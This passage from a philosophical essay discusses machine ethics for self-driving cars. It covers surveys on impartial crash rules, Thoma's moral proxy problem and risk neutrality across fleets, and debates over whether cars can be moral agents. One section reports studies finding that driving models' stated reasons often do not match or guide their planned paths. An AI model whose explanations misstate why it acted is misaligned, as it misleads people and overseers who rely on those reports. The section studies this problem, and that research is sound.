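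Some argue that self-driving cars should ignore age when choosing whom to save. The Moral Machine, a mass online survey about such choices, found a strong preference for sparing the young, but it forced people to choose a victim. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat people of all ages equally, 61.1% chose it in one study. Moral theories also differ. Kantian ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, whereas a utilitarian might favour younger people because they have more life ahead of them. On this view, the human right to non-discrimination settles the matter when public opinion and moral theories are divided.

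A car told to treat people equally still needs a rule for choosing where to go. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) therefore separated impartiality, which only rules out using personal characteristics, from the rule that picks a manoeuvre. They gave 102 people nine versions of a crash in which a car with faulty brakes would kill one of two people. The pairs were a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. Participants could choose whom to save or pick one of three impartial rules: inaction, a random choice, or alternation between the two kinds of victim.

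People chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it more often when it meant inaction (76%) than when it meant a random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). The rate varied even more with the pair of people involved: 90% for the man and the woman, 74% for the doctor and the homeless person, and 41% for the child and the elderly person.

This is awkward for a regulator who means to be society's proxy. In the age case, most of these participants wanted to save the child, and the human-rights tie-breaker would probably overrule them. Paulo and Kirchmair can accept that, because they never proposed government by survey. But it means that the rule expresses a considered public position, which officials, courts and philosophers have helped to shape, and which many of the public may reject. (A sample of 102 is also thin support for a rule that would govern every car in a country.)

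Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his article as a doctoral candidate, broadly likes the procedure but finds faults in the evidence and the engineering. His most damaging criticism may be of the evidence for what Paulo and Kirchmair suggest is their book's most important finding, the widespread preference for saving the larger group. They report that 81.6% of participants in one of Bigman and Gray's studies kept this preference even when they could choose equal treatment, and that 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer read the supplementary data and thinks the two figures are swapped. If he is right, most participants in that study chose equal treatment, and the finding loses much of its support from surveys that allow an impartial answer. The later study with Bigman can't settle this because every choice in it was between one person and another.

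Hölzer also complains that Paulo and Kirchmair set probabilities aside when they defend thought experiments about crashes, and then tell regulators that probabilities matter. A real car can't reliably detect anyone's age, gender or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of it. When it swerves, it may lose grip, roll over or surprise other drivers. He concludes that a car should brake by default and take evasive action only if it can reliably estimate the added risk.

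That advice is sensible for the last second before a crash, but it covers only a small part of the problem. Krügel argues that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes doesn't avoid the ethical questions that arise when cars distribute risks in ordinary traffic. Braking by default also predictably puts the risk on whoever is in the lane ahead. Many people may accept this, judging by how many of Paulo and colleagues' participants preferred inaction, but it is still a decision about who bears the risk.

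### The moral proxy problem

So far the argument for a common rule has been that people would be safer under it or would approve of it. Neither shows that the car should act for society rather than for its owner. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom such machines should act for. She assumes that the machines can't yet bear moral responsibility themselves, so they must be acting on behalf of some person or group.

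The philosopher Johanna Thoma distinguishes two levels of principal. Low-level agents are the people who would have faced the individual choice if the machine didn't exist, such as the driver of a car. High-level agents, who include designers, distributors and regulators, can control the behaviour of many machines at once. A swerve is a single decision from a low-level agent's perspective, but one instance of a policy for a whole fleet from a high-level agent's.

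The answer matters both for deciding who is responsible and for describing the decision the car has to make, but settling one of these doesn't always settle the other. A maker could study what its customers would want in a crash and program each car accordingly, without giving anyone a knob. The maker would then be taking the low-level perspective on each choice, but would still bear most of the responsibility, since the users never had any control.

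Thoma's distinction exposes a gap in the usual argument for personal ethics settings, including Millar's. The argument is that a mandatory setting is paternalistic. But making a choice for somebody is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully theirs, so anyone who makes this objection already assumes that the car is the owner's proxy and can't use the objection to prove it.

Some philosophers have hoped that it would make no practical difference whether a car acts for its user or for society. Where cars affect one another, everyone may prefer a common rule, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a car that follows such a rule serves both its user and society. Thoma adds the examples of fuel-efficient driving and coordinated driving that prevents traffic jams. But she argues that even where cars don't affect one another, the right thing to do in a particular emergency can depend on whether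 one person or a whole department is considering it, if the outcomes are uncertain.

### One lane change and a hundred thousand

Her argument is about risk neutrality, which means choosing the option with the best expected result, however widely the possible results are spread. Offered £100 for certain or a 50% chance of £300, a risk-neutral person takes the gamble, because it is worth £150 on average. Plenty of people would take the £100, perhaps because the first £100 is more useful to them than the next £200. That explanation doesn't apply to lives if every life counts the same.

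Yet people can be cautious when lives are at stake. Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Choosing the second saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, but she thinks many people would choose the first and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Designers don't usually leave room for such caution, because the standard approach is to have a machine maximise the expected value of some measure of success. The path-scoring formula given earlier works the same way.

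Now suppose someone must set a policy for a hundred independent accidents of this kind. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is about 0.04%. At this scale, the cautious policy would be hard to defend.

Thoma's driving example has the same structure. A self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. A car carrying two people is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will fall in front of it and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

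| | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal crash in one case | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Deaths in a fatal crash | 1 | 2 |
| Expected deaths in one case | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths in 100,000 independent cases | 300 | 200 |

A risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks that many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, and that they could reasonably do so.

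Thoma thinks staying put is no longer reasonable for someone who sets the policy for 100,000 independent cases. The total number of deaths under each policy will probably be close to its average. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 people is about 0.14% (she puts it slightly lower, at under 0.1%), and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. Changing lanes kills 100 fewer people on average, and the standard deviation of the difference is about 26. Changing lanes would do worse only if the difference were nearly four standard deviations from its average, and the chance of this is roughly one in ten thousand.

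So a low-level proxy, which stands in for the driver, may need to be cautious where a high-level proxy, which stands in for the regulator, should be risk-neutral. This is consistent because the driver and the regulator face different decisions. One car's choice doesn't alter the risks in anyone else's case, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. A cautious driver therefore has no selfish reason to welcome the regulator's rule, which makes her car do something she wouldn't have done.

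The lane-change example is less persuasive than the rescue example. Staying in the lane avoids the worst outcome but triples the chance that somebody dies, so it isn't obvious which choice is more cautious. A driver who weighs outcomes by their probability should stay only if she thinks a crash that kills two people is more than three times as bad as a crash that kills one. Someone might hold that view, but it is hardly ordinary prudence. It is much more natural for the rescue centre to want certain success.

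The policy argument also needs a large number of cases when the options are close. Thoma says that a risk-neutral centre would still choose a 34% chance of saving three people, an average of 1.02 lives, over saving one for certain. Over 100 such accidents, the gambling policy would save fewer people than the certain option about 46% of the time. It would need about 27,000 independent accidents to have a 99% chance of saving more. A big fleet might meet that many, but a rescue service would not in any planner's career. The high-level perspective is therefore a matter of degree, and a company with fifty cars may have nearly as much reason to be cautious as a single driver.

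### Why sharing the responsibility gets harder

Many writers hold that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, for example, argue that when many people and systems contribute to an action, responsibility is distributed among them. Sharing responsibility would be fairly easy to accept if the best design were the same from every perspective, because nobody could complain that the design suited someone else's decision and not theirs.

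In Thoma's examples, users and designers would choose differently. If cars stay in their lane because drivers prefer it, about 100 more people die for every 100,000 cases, and the designers can protest that they would never have chosen that policy for a fleet. If the designers instead make the cars change lanes because they looked at the totals, a user whose car kills a couple in the next lane can protest that she would have stayed in her own. Thoma thinks that anyone who will be held responsible for a choice has some claim to have it framed from their own perspective, and the car can't satisfy both the designers' claim and the user's.

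This is a serious problem for the idea that users and makers are jointly responsible for the same manoeuvre. It is less of a problem if they divide the responsibility. The maker could be responsible for the policy, and the user for maintaining the car, for not sending it out in a blizzard and for any settings she is allowed to change. Neither would then have to defend the other's decisions. But the user would not be responsible for the lane change at all, so anyone who adopts this division has mostly accepted the high-level view.

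### Errors that a whole fleet repeats

Thoma's totals assume that the 100,000 cases are independent, like separate tosses of a coin. This is reasonable for 100,000 human drivers, who misjudge things in different ways. But cars that run the same software can all misjudge the same thing and fail together, as the Waymo cars did when they stalled during San Francisco's power cut.

The difference is clearer if the example changes slightly. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the fleet's software consistently underestimates how fast cars approach from behind, and that changing lanes leads to a fatal crash in 0.4% of cases if it does and about 0.084% if it doesn't. Averaged over both possibilities, the risk in each single case is still 0.1%, and the expected total is still 200 deaths. But there is now a 5% chance that the policy leads to about 800 deaths, compared with 300 if the cars had stayed in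 their lane.

The chance that changing lanes turns out worse has risen from about one in ten thousand to about one in twenty. More cases won't lower it, because either every car has the flaw or none does. A regulator might reasonably give up some expected benefit to avoid this risk, for much the same reason that the driver was cautious about the single case. Thoma shows that independent risks call for risk neutrality from the high-level perspective, but a fleet's risks are only partly independent.

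This is not a reason to prefer staying in lane, because the software could just as easily misjudge the stumbling pedestrian, and then staying would carry the hidden risk. Nor is it a reason to return the decision to the owner, who is worse placed than anyone to notice an error across the fleet. A maker also doesn't have to commit to all 100,000 cases at once. After 10,000 lane changes, it would expect about 20 deaths if its estimate were correct and about 80 if the flaw existed, so it could probably find the flaw and send out a correction. The high-level perspective is safest when someone monitors the totals and can change the policy.

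### What each answer costs

The best argument for the low-level answer is liberal neutrality, the idea that governments and large companies should not impose one view on questions about which reasonable people disagree. How much risk to accept seems to be such a question. Letting individuals decide would mean giving cars a personal risk setting as well as the ethics setting. Thoma suggests that a maker who doesn't know what a user would want could adopt the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable.

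An owner decides to send the car out, may be sitting in it when it hits someone, and has to live with the memory. She may well feel responsible for a decision that strangers made, and Thoma regards that as a considerable burden.

However, cautious cars would almost certainly kill more people in total if the risks were independent. Neutrality between owners also leaves out everyone else on the road. In the lane-change case, the passenger is safe whatever happens, and the owner, unlike Millar's Steve, has nothing at stake except her conscience. Yet her attitude to risk would determine how the danger falls on the person at the roadside and the two people in the other car, who bear all of it.

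The high-level answer avoids the worse overall outcomes and fits how cars are made, since designers settle thousands of cases at once. It also reduces the role of luck. Two owners may use identical cars in the same way, and only one meets the stumbling pedestrian. Some philosophers therefore want all users to bear the responsibility collectively, and placing it on the maker would address the same unfairness.

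The main drawback of treating the car as a proxy for its maker or for society is centralised control. The state has never been able to tell human drivers in detail what to do in an emergency, but software makes such instructions possible. Governments or companies would gain authority over decisions that millions of people used to make separately, and would sometimes use it to make cars behave in ways that most thoughtful drivers would not. Whether that is a loss depends partly on how good the drivers' decisions were. Few people would mind giving up decisions made in panic, but deliberate choices about how much danger to accept are harder to give up.

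In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović treats the choice between personal and mandatory ethics settings as part of a trilemma and, as his title indicates, favours having neither. A maker could leave out any rule written for tragic dilemmas, but its software would still weigh risks in ordinary driving. A car without an ethics setting would probably still be its maker's proxy, but fewer people would know it.

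### Taxis with no owner on board

Thoma's low-level agent is easy to identify in a private car but hard to identify in a robotaxi. The taxi driver would once have faced the emergency, and no one has taken the driver's place.

The passenger is the nearest substitute, but a weak one. She didn't choose the car, can't inspect or maintain it and may never see it again after a ten-minute ride. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that anyone inside a fully automated vehicle is a passenger with no responsibility for how it behaves. That seems right for a robotaxi, and it defeats one argument for the low-level answer, that users need a say because they will be held responsible. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board whose values a low-level proxy could carry out.

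The owner's claim doesn't help either, because the owner is the company. Its decision about how a car should treat a stumbling pedestrian applies to all its cars, so the owner's perspective and the fleet's perspective are the same. The low-level answer could still apply to privately owned driverless cars, such as a customer's own Cybercab, but in the driverless services that already carry passengers, only the company decides how the cars behave.

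The part of Millar's argument that concerns only a person's own safety still applies to a taxi, since an operator could let a passenger choose before the ride to accept more risk for the sake of others.

Which high-level agent the car should serve remains unsettled. Thoma's argument concerns how to treat risk once someone has decided what counts as a good result, and the operator and the public may disagree about that. A taxi company can be risk-neutral and still count lost customer goodwill alongside lost lives. It favors its passengers' safety over pedestrians' partly because passengers pay. If the car is to be society's proxy, a public body has to set at least the weights that apply to people outside the car, since they have no contract with the company and can't take their business elsewhere.

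## The case that a car can be a moral agent without a mind

Thoma asks whom a car acts for because she assumes that machines can't yet bear moral responsibility themselves. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that something can be a moral agent even without responsibility, free will or mental states. They call this "mind-less morality". If they are right, an investigator could find that the robotaxi in the narrow street acted wrongly when it hit the cyclist, even if nobody at the company had done anything wrong.

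They count an action as open to moral judgement if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as any agent capable of such an action. A landslide can also kill people, so the definition depends mostly on what counts as an agent.

### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer considers when describing something. Floridi and Sanders imagine overhearing a conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, has noticed that the engine isn't the original. Carole, an economist, talks about its fuel consumption and resale value. They are probably discussing a car, and each describes it correctly at a different level.

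Whether something is an agent likewise has no answer, on this view, until someone fixes the level. The right level for agency is one at which an observer can check for three properties:

- Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its internal state without an immediate stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

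To show that these are enough, they imagine watching two carers in a hospital through a camera. Both respond to the patients, make flexible decisions and revise their methods. One kills a patient and the other cures one. One carer is human and the other is a machine, but the camera doesn't show which is which. They argue that anyone who would call the human a moral agent on this evidence should call the machine one too.

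The example is less decisive than it looks, because a camera often can't distinguish a murder from an accident, and nobody concludes that the two are morally the same. Floridi and Sanders can reply that what the camera misses, such as the carer's intentions, affects whether she deserves blame but not whether she acted. Their whole position depends on separating those two questions.

### A driving system against the three criteria

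A driving system is plainly interactive. It responds to a cyclist, and the cyclist responds to its braking.

Autonomy in this technical sense is also easy to achieve. When a van hides a child from the cameras, the prediction software can keep estimating where she is, so the system changes state without new camera data on her. A kitchen timer also has this kind of autonomy, which is much less than philosophers usually mean by the word.

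Adaptability is harder to judge, and Floridi and Sanders explain it with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each possible position, and the coloured beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. Menace stops losing after enough games because the operator changes the beads after each one. They remove the beads that Menace played after a defeat, add a duplicate of each after a draw, and quadruple them after a win.

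Someone who watches a single game sees no learning. Over a whole tournament, the observer sees the play improve, so at that level Menace is adaptable and counts as an agent. But an observer who can also look inside the boxes sees a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

Makers typically train driving software centrally and install a version that stays fixed until the next update. A car with fixed software that has just hit a child will treat the next child in exactly the same way. It may brake earlier on a wet road, but only because it is applying a rule it already had to a new input.

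Suppose the fleet's cars pass parked vans at 30 miles an hour in March, one of them hits a child in April, and by June they all pass at 20 because engineers studied the crash and changed the software. A resident who watched the fleet for a year might think it had learned from experience. Menace also needed a person to move its beads, but that person followed a manual, whereas the engineers decide which crashes matter and what the cars should learn from them. If the engineers are part of the agent, then the adaptable agent is the company together with its cars. If the engineers aren't part of it, a washing machine that receives new firmware would seem to be adaptable too.

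A single car probably fails the third criterion between updates, while the company and its fleet together meet it. A car that kept learning as it drove would have a better claim, but an engineer who could read all of its code would see a fixed learning rule, as in Menace.

Floridi and Sanders think that the outside view suits most modern software because its users can't inspect the code. Oddly, their view implies that a maker could turn an agent into a mere mechanism by publishing its code. Floridi and Sanders deny that all levels of abstraction are equally good, and a defender could add that a pedestrian needs to know how the car will behave, while a crash investigator needs to know why it behaved as it did. That is a reasonable way to choose a description of the car, but a less reasonable way to decide whether it did wrong, because if the swerve was wrong, it should still be wrong after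 the investigator has read the code.

*Levels of abstraction* can also be used against the view they were meant to support. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses them to distinguish computers from human moral agents, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. This question hardly arises for frozen driving software, because its rules change only when the designers change them.

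### A threshold for good and bad driving

Because an agent without a mind has no motives to examine, Floridi and Sanders propose judging it by a threshold, which consists of a formula that turns observable facts into a number and a tolerance that the number must not exceed. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For software that filters email, the formula might be the percentage of messages it misplaces, which allows for occasional mistakes. A fleet of cars needs a similar allowance, because any fleet that drives far enough will injure someone.

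Suppose a regulator tolerates 2 injuries per million miles, and some driving software has a true rate of 1.5. The software meets this standard, but it may appear not to if the regulator examines too few miles. The table uses these invented rates and assumes that injuries occur independently.

| What the regulator judges | Miles driven | Expected injuries | Most injuries allowed | Chance of exceeding the tolerance |
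|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car for a year | 50,000 | 0.075 | 0 | 7% |
| A small fleet | 2 million | 3 | 4 | 18% |
| A large fleet | 50 million | 75 | 100 | Under 1% |

About one car in fourteen would count as evil after a year, although it runs the same software as the rest and differs only in luck. It makes more sense to judge the software over as many miles as possible. This also suggests that the agent, if there is one, is the shared driving software and not any particular car.

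Floridi and Sanders accept that people must use ethical judgement to choose the tolerance. People must also choose the formula. If it only counted injuries, a fleet could shift risk from its passengers to cyclists and still pass, provided the total stayed low. Choosing a formula therefore reopens the dispute about how much weight to give different people's lives, and a regulator that settles it is deciding how cars should treat people. A car could be an agent by the three criteria and still be society's proxy, because society would set the standards it has to meet.

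### Correcting an agent that nobody blames

Floridi and Sanders think the only strong objection to their view is that it would be absurd to praise or blame a program. They agree that it would be absurd, but deny that it matters. A search dog that finds a lost walker is the source of a good act, even though the dog treats the search as a game. Parents judge what a small child does long before they hold her responsible for it. So the dog and the child are accountable but not morally responsible.

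The dog is a closer match for a car than the child is, because parents correct a child partly so that she will become responsible, and no one updates a car's software for that purpose.

Society responds to human wrongdoers with disapproval, isolation or, at the extreme, execution. For software, Floridi and Sanders suggest the parallel responses of monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. Modifying driving software would usually mean updating it, as Tesla did to remove the rolling stop. Disconnecting it would mean withdrawing the fleet from a city, or from all public roads, while engineers look for the fault. Deleting it would mean retiring that version for good. Scrapping the car that hit the cyclist would achieve almost nothing, since the rest of the fleet would still drive the same way.

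Correction is meant to prevent further harm, not to punish the car, so it has to address the actual cause. If the robotaxi swerved because of a badly chosen severity weight, engineers can change the weight. If it underestimated the chance of hitting the cyclist, they may need to collect more examples and retrain the network. Correction can also start before anyone has settled who was at fault.

But correcting the car doesn't excuse the people who made it. Floridi and Sanders want to stop looking for a guilty human only where there isn't one, and Floridi later assigned extensive responsibilities to the creators of artificial agents.

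### Whether the criteria admit too much

The obvious objection is that the criteria include things that nobody regards as moral agents. SmartPaint changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to crack the structure it covers. Floridi and Sanders accept that it is an agent at a suitable level of abstraction, and on a bridge it could presumably do moral good. The criteria also make an email filter an agent capable of evil.

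One defence is that the criteria still exclude a great deal. A rock isn't autonomous, an ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt, and most objects fail at every level. A defender can also say that admitting the paint matters little, since being a moral agent in this sense brings neither blame nor rights. Floridi and Sanders describe extending the class of moral agents as the main drawback of their approach, but the approach also lets people identify the source of a harm without finding a human culprit.

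This defence succeeds by making "moral agency" mean much less. A safety engineer can already call a car that hits people too often unsafe or defective. Calling it a bad moral agent adds something only if a car can act wrongly without being defective. That may be possible, for example if careful engineers built a car that met every standard but the standards were unjust. Even then, it seems more natural to criticise the standards than the car.

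### Stricter tests and intermediate grades

Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, builds on this approach but sets stricter conditions. A robot must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, its behaviour must be so complex that people have to explain it by attributing to the robot an intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that makes sense only if it has a responsibility to others. The robot need only appear to have intentions and beliefs. Sullins thinks nobody can prove that human beings have more than the appearance of them either.

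A robotaxi meets the first condition when it drives itself, but not when someone steers it remotely. Whether it meets the second is doubtful, because an engineer can explain a swerve by comparing the scores the car gave three paths, even if a passer-by might say the car was trying to save a child. The third is even harder to meet, because a penalty for collisions explains why the car yields to pedestrians without assuming that it has a sense of duty. Sullins admits that no machine yet meets his full standard, though he regards some existing robots as moral agents "of a sort". He recommends treating machines in between like guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to their owners and operators.

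Sullins also answers the objection that a robot only does what it is programmed to do. The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord made this point with PERI, a robot programmed to either hold a globe or drop it. Adding a random element would make PERI unpredictable but no freer. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program people as well, so everybody may fail the test that PERI fails. This is a good reason not to demand absolute free will, but it doesn't show that PERI and a person are alike, because PERI can't question its program the way a person can question their upbringing.

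Other writers treat moral agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, distinguishes four grades of ethical agent. His examples of the second grade include cash machines and autopilots, but he does not himself assign self-driving cars to a grade.

| Grade | What it takes | Cars that qualify |
|---|---|---|
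| Ethical-impact agent | Its use has ethical consequences | All cars, even those with human drivers |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design builds in safe or ethical automatic responses | Waymo's robotaxis; Teslas using Full Self-Driving, with a supervising driver |
| Explicit ethical agent | It applies general ethical principles to varied situations | At most, experimental cars whose planners contain explicit ethical rules |
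| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements in a wide range of situations and can often justify them | None |

Moor notes in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a machine can belong to more than one grade, and he allows that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. A planner that gives cyclists a severity weight is close to that line. It applies the weight to situations no engineer foresaw, but "implicit" still seems the better label because nothing in the planner represents why injuring a cyclist is bad.

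In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues that things in the weaker grades of ethical agency are not agents at all. That seems right for the lowest grade, which would include a parked car that blocks an ambulance, but it is more debatable for a system that selects among paths.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen rate machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A machine low on both has only operational morality, because its designers have made all the moral decisions in advance. Between that and full moral agency is a wide range they call functional morality, where a machine can assess and respond to some moral features of its situation. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but little sensitivity. A robotaxi has more of both, since it distinguishes a cyclist from a traffic cone, but its autonomy has grown much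 faster than its sensitivity. It can cross a city alone but doesn't understand why a frightened pedestrian deserves more room. Moor's single scale tends to hide this gap between autonomy and sensitivity.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models produce a sentence explaining each manoeuvre, which might seem to move them up Moor's scale. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It generates a planned path and a short "chain of causation", for example that the car is stopping to yield to a pedestrian. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improved the consistency between its reasoning and its actions by 37%.

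These models are moving towards ordinary cars. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses how to run them on a car's own computer. In October 2026, Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA extended a partnership that uses Alpamayo software and aims at driverless limousines (Zurvas, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, 2026).

A stated reason could make a car an explicit ethical agent only if it expressed an ethical principle and guided the car. Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee that the reason guides the car. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the module that plans the path uses the model's internal record of the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the stated reason. It can therefore plan without relying on the reason. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, warns that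 a reason produced alongside a path may not have caused it.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models' stated reasons affect their planned paths. They kept the images the same, rewrote each model's reason to call for a different manoeuvre, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase that kept the reason's meaning. For Alpamayo-1.5, the most responsive model, the largest effect was about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to deleting the text or replacing it with a row of dots than to changing its meaning.

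The researchers also checked whether each model's unedited reason matched the model's own path. In scenes where the reason described a move to the left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and test scenes | Scenes with a stated direction | Path went that way | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first set | 202 | 187 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, second set | 74 | 66 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, second set | 121 | 59 | 49% |
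| Alpamayo-1.5, second set | 155 | 71 | 46% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test may be too strict, because a car that edges left on a road bending right can still end up on the right. AutoVLA's result is more informative. Its stated reasons usually matched its turns, but changing their meaning had little effect on where it went, so the reasons apparently described the driving without guiding it much.

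Other tests found similar gaps. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) slightly altered the text that driving models receive alongside the images. The models still gave the correct reason, such as waiting at a red light, but planned to move anyway. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car's behaviour and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly didn't tend to plan more accurate paths.

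The connection between a model's stated reasoning and its actions need not be weak. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers replaced the reasoning text in a navigation model and its score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the text did control the decision there. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model to keep its observations, reasons and actions consistent, and it scored 4% higher for faithfulness than the best existing method. They note that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, since a model could still choose its path through a different process and produce a matching explanation.

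Even a faithful reason would usually be the wrong kind for Moor's third grade, the explicit ethical agent. "Slowing for the pedestrian" describes a fact about the road. An explicit ethical agent would need something like a principle that pedestrians' safety matters more than a passenger's time, and would have to apply it when the two conflict. The Alpamayo models therefore still seem to be implicit agents that also produce commentary. People sometimes invent reasons for their own behaviour too, so unfaithful commentary doesn't prove that a system lacks reasons, but it is poor evidence that the system has them.

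On Floridi and Sanders' account, a car can be a moral agent without commenting on what it does. Commentary would still give an observer something else to judge, because a car that announces it is yielding and then drives on misleads anyone who relies on the announcement.

### Companies as mindless agents

Corporations are a precedent for agency without a single human mind behind it. The philosopher Christian List (2021) observes that companies, courts and states can act as intentional, goal-directed agents. He tentatively concludes that artificial systems might, under certain conditions, also qualify as responsible moral agents. This is a stronger claim than saying they can be held accountable without being blamed.

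In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) think the differences make corporations the wrong model. One difference that matters for cars is that a company contains people who can understand a complaint. If a cyclist's family writes to a robotaxi operator, someone there can see that the family is right and argue for a change, which no part of the car can do.

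List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have designed them to be moral or someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first option demands too much of current technology, and that a liability agreement works only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. A robotaxi operator probably meets that condition because it is already a corporate agent. Sullins recommends asking whether the whole group is the agent when machines act together. For a robotaxi fleet, the group that learns from crashes and can answer complaints includes the company's staff, so the operator is a stronger candidate for moral agency than any of its cars.

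### Asking how to treat the car

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, think philosophers should stop arguing about whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency. They find the debate conceptually confused, of little practical use, and deadlocked between those who require a mind and those who look only at function. They would instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency.

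The question of whether a car can be a moral agent can be split into easier questions about how to treat it. A regulator can sensibly test, license and suspend driving software, as it does human drivers, and none of that requires a mind. Asking the car to explain a crash is worthwhile only if the reasons it gives reflect how it chose its path, and expecting remorse from it would be pointless.

The proposal by Behdadi and Munthe works best for practices whose purpose is safety. It is harder to apply to blame, because people who blame a driver usually want her to recognise what she did. Whether it makes sense to include a car in that practice depends on whether the car could recognise what it did, so the question about minds still matters for blame.

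## The case that a car is not a moral agent

Philosophers who deny that a car can be a moral agent usually say it lacks something a human driver has, such as intentions, feelings, moral judgement or values that nobody else installed. Floridi and Sanders could accept much of this, because their "mindless morality" requires none of these things. The dispute is about moral agency in a fuller sense, where an agent can deserve praise or blame. Some objections apply only to current driving systems, while others would apply to any machine that people design.

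### Intentions and the people behind them

Philosophers commonly distinguish an action from mere behaviour, such as a sneeze, by its causes. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions for action from this tradition. The agent has mental states, including an intending to act. Something outward happens, such as a movement of the body. The mental states cause it, it has an effect, and the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. When the robotaxi hits the cyclist, internal states of its planner turn the wheels and the turn injures her, so only the condition about mental states is in doubt. Johnson argues that no computer meets it:

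1. Behaviour is a moral action only if its causes include an intending to act.
2. An intending to act comes from the agent's freedom.
3. Computers have no mental states, and even if people counted their internal states as mental, none would be an intending that comes from freedom.
4. Therefore a computer is not, by itself, a moral agent.

Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about Mary, who they think is about to do something reprehensible. John picks up a gun and shoots her, and Jack doesn't. She thinks the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. Two robotaxis could not differ in this way. If they ran the same software on identical sensor data and only one swerved, engineers would look for a fault or a random step in the program.

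Many philosophers would reject this account of John. They think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, so some other difference between the two men must explain why only one of them fired. Johnson also concedes that nobody can know whether the unpredictability of some computers resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a reason to be unsure whether machines could be moral agents, but she concludes that they never can be.

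Johnson's positive account of computers is more persuasive. She calls them moral entities because they are neither agents nor neutral. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a battle. It explodes without an operator, and neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But people built it to explode under pressure and chose the field, so Johnson attributes the death to the designer, the user and the device together. She applies the same reasoning to a program that learns better ways to break into computers, because it learns as someone programmed it to. If its makers can't predict what it will do, they have taken a risk.

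The robotaxi's designer is its maker, and its user is presumably the operator that sent the empty car down the street. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers describe computers in terms that make them close to moral proxies.

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, turned this idea against Floridi and Sanders, who let the observer's level of abstraction settle whether something is an agent. Their argument is roughly this:

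1. People can describe a computer system at several levels of abstraction, and the system itself doesn't determine which is correct.
2. A description that omits the designers and operators hides people who could have built or used the system differently.
3. Therefore, when agency and responsibility are at issue, people should describe the system as tethered to the humans behind it.

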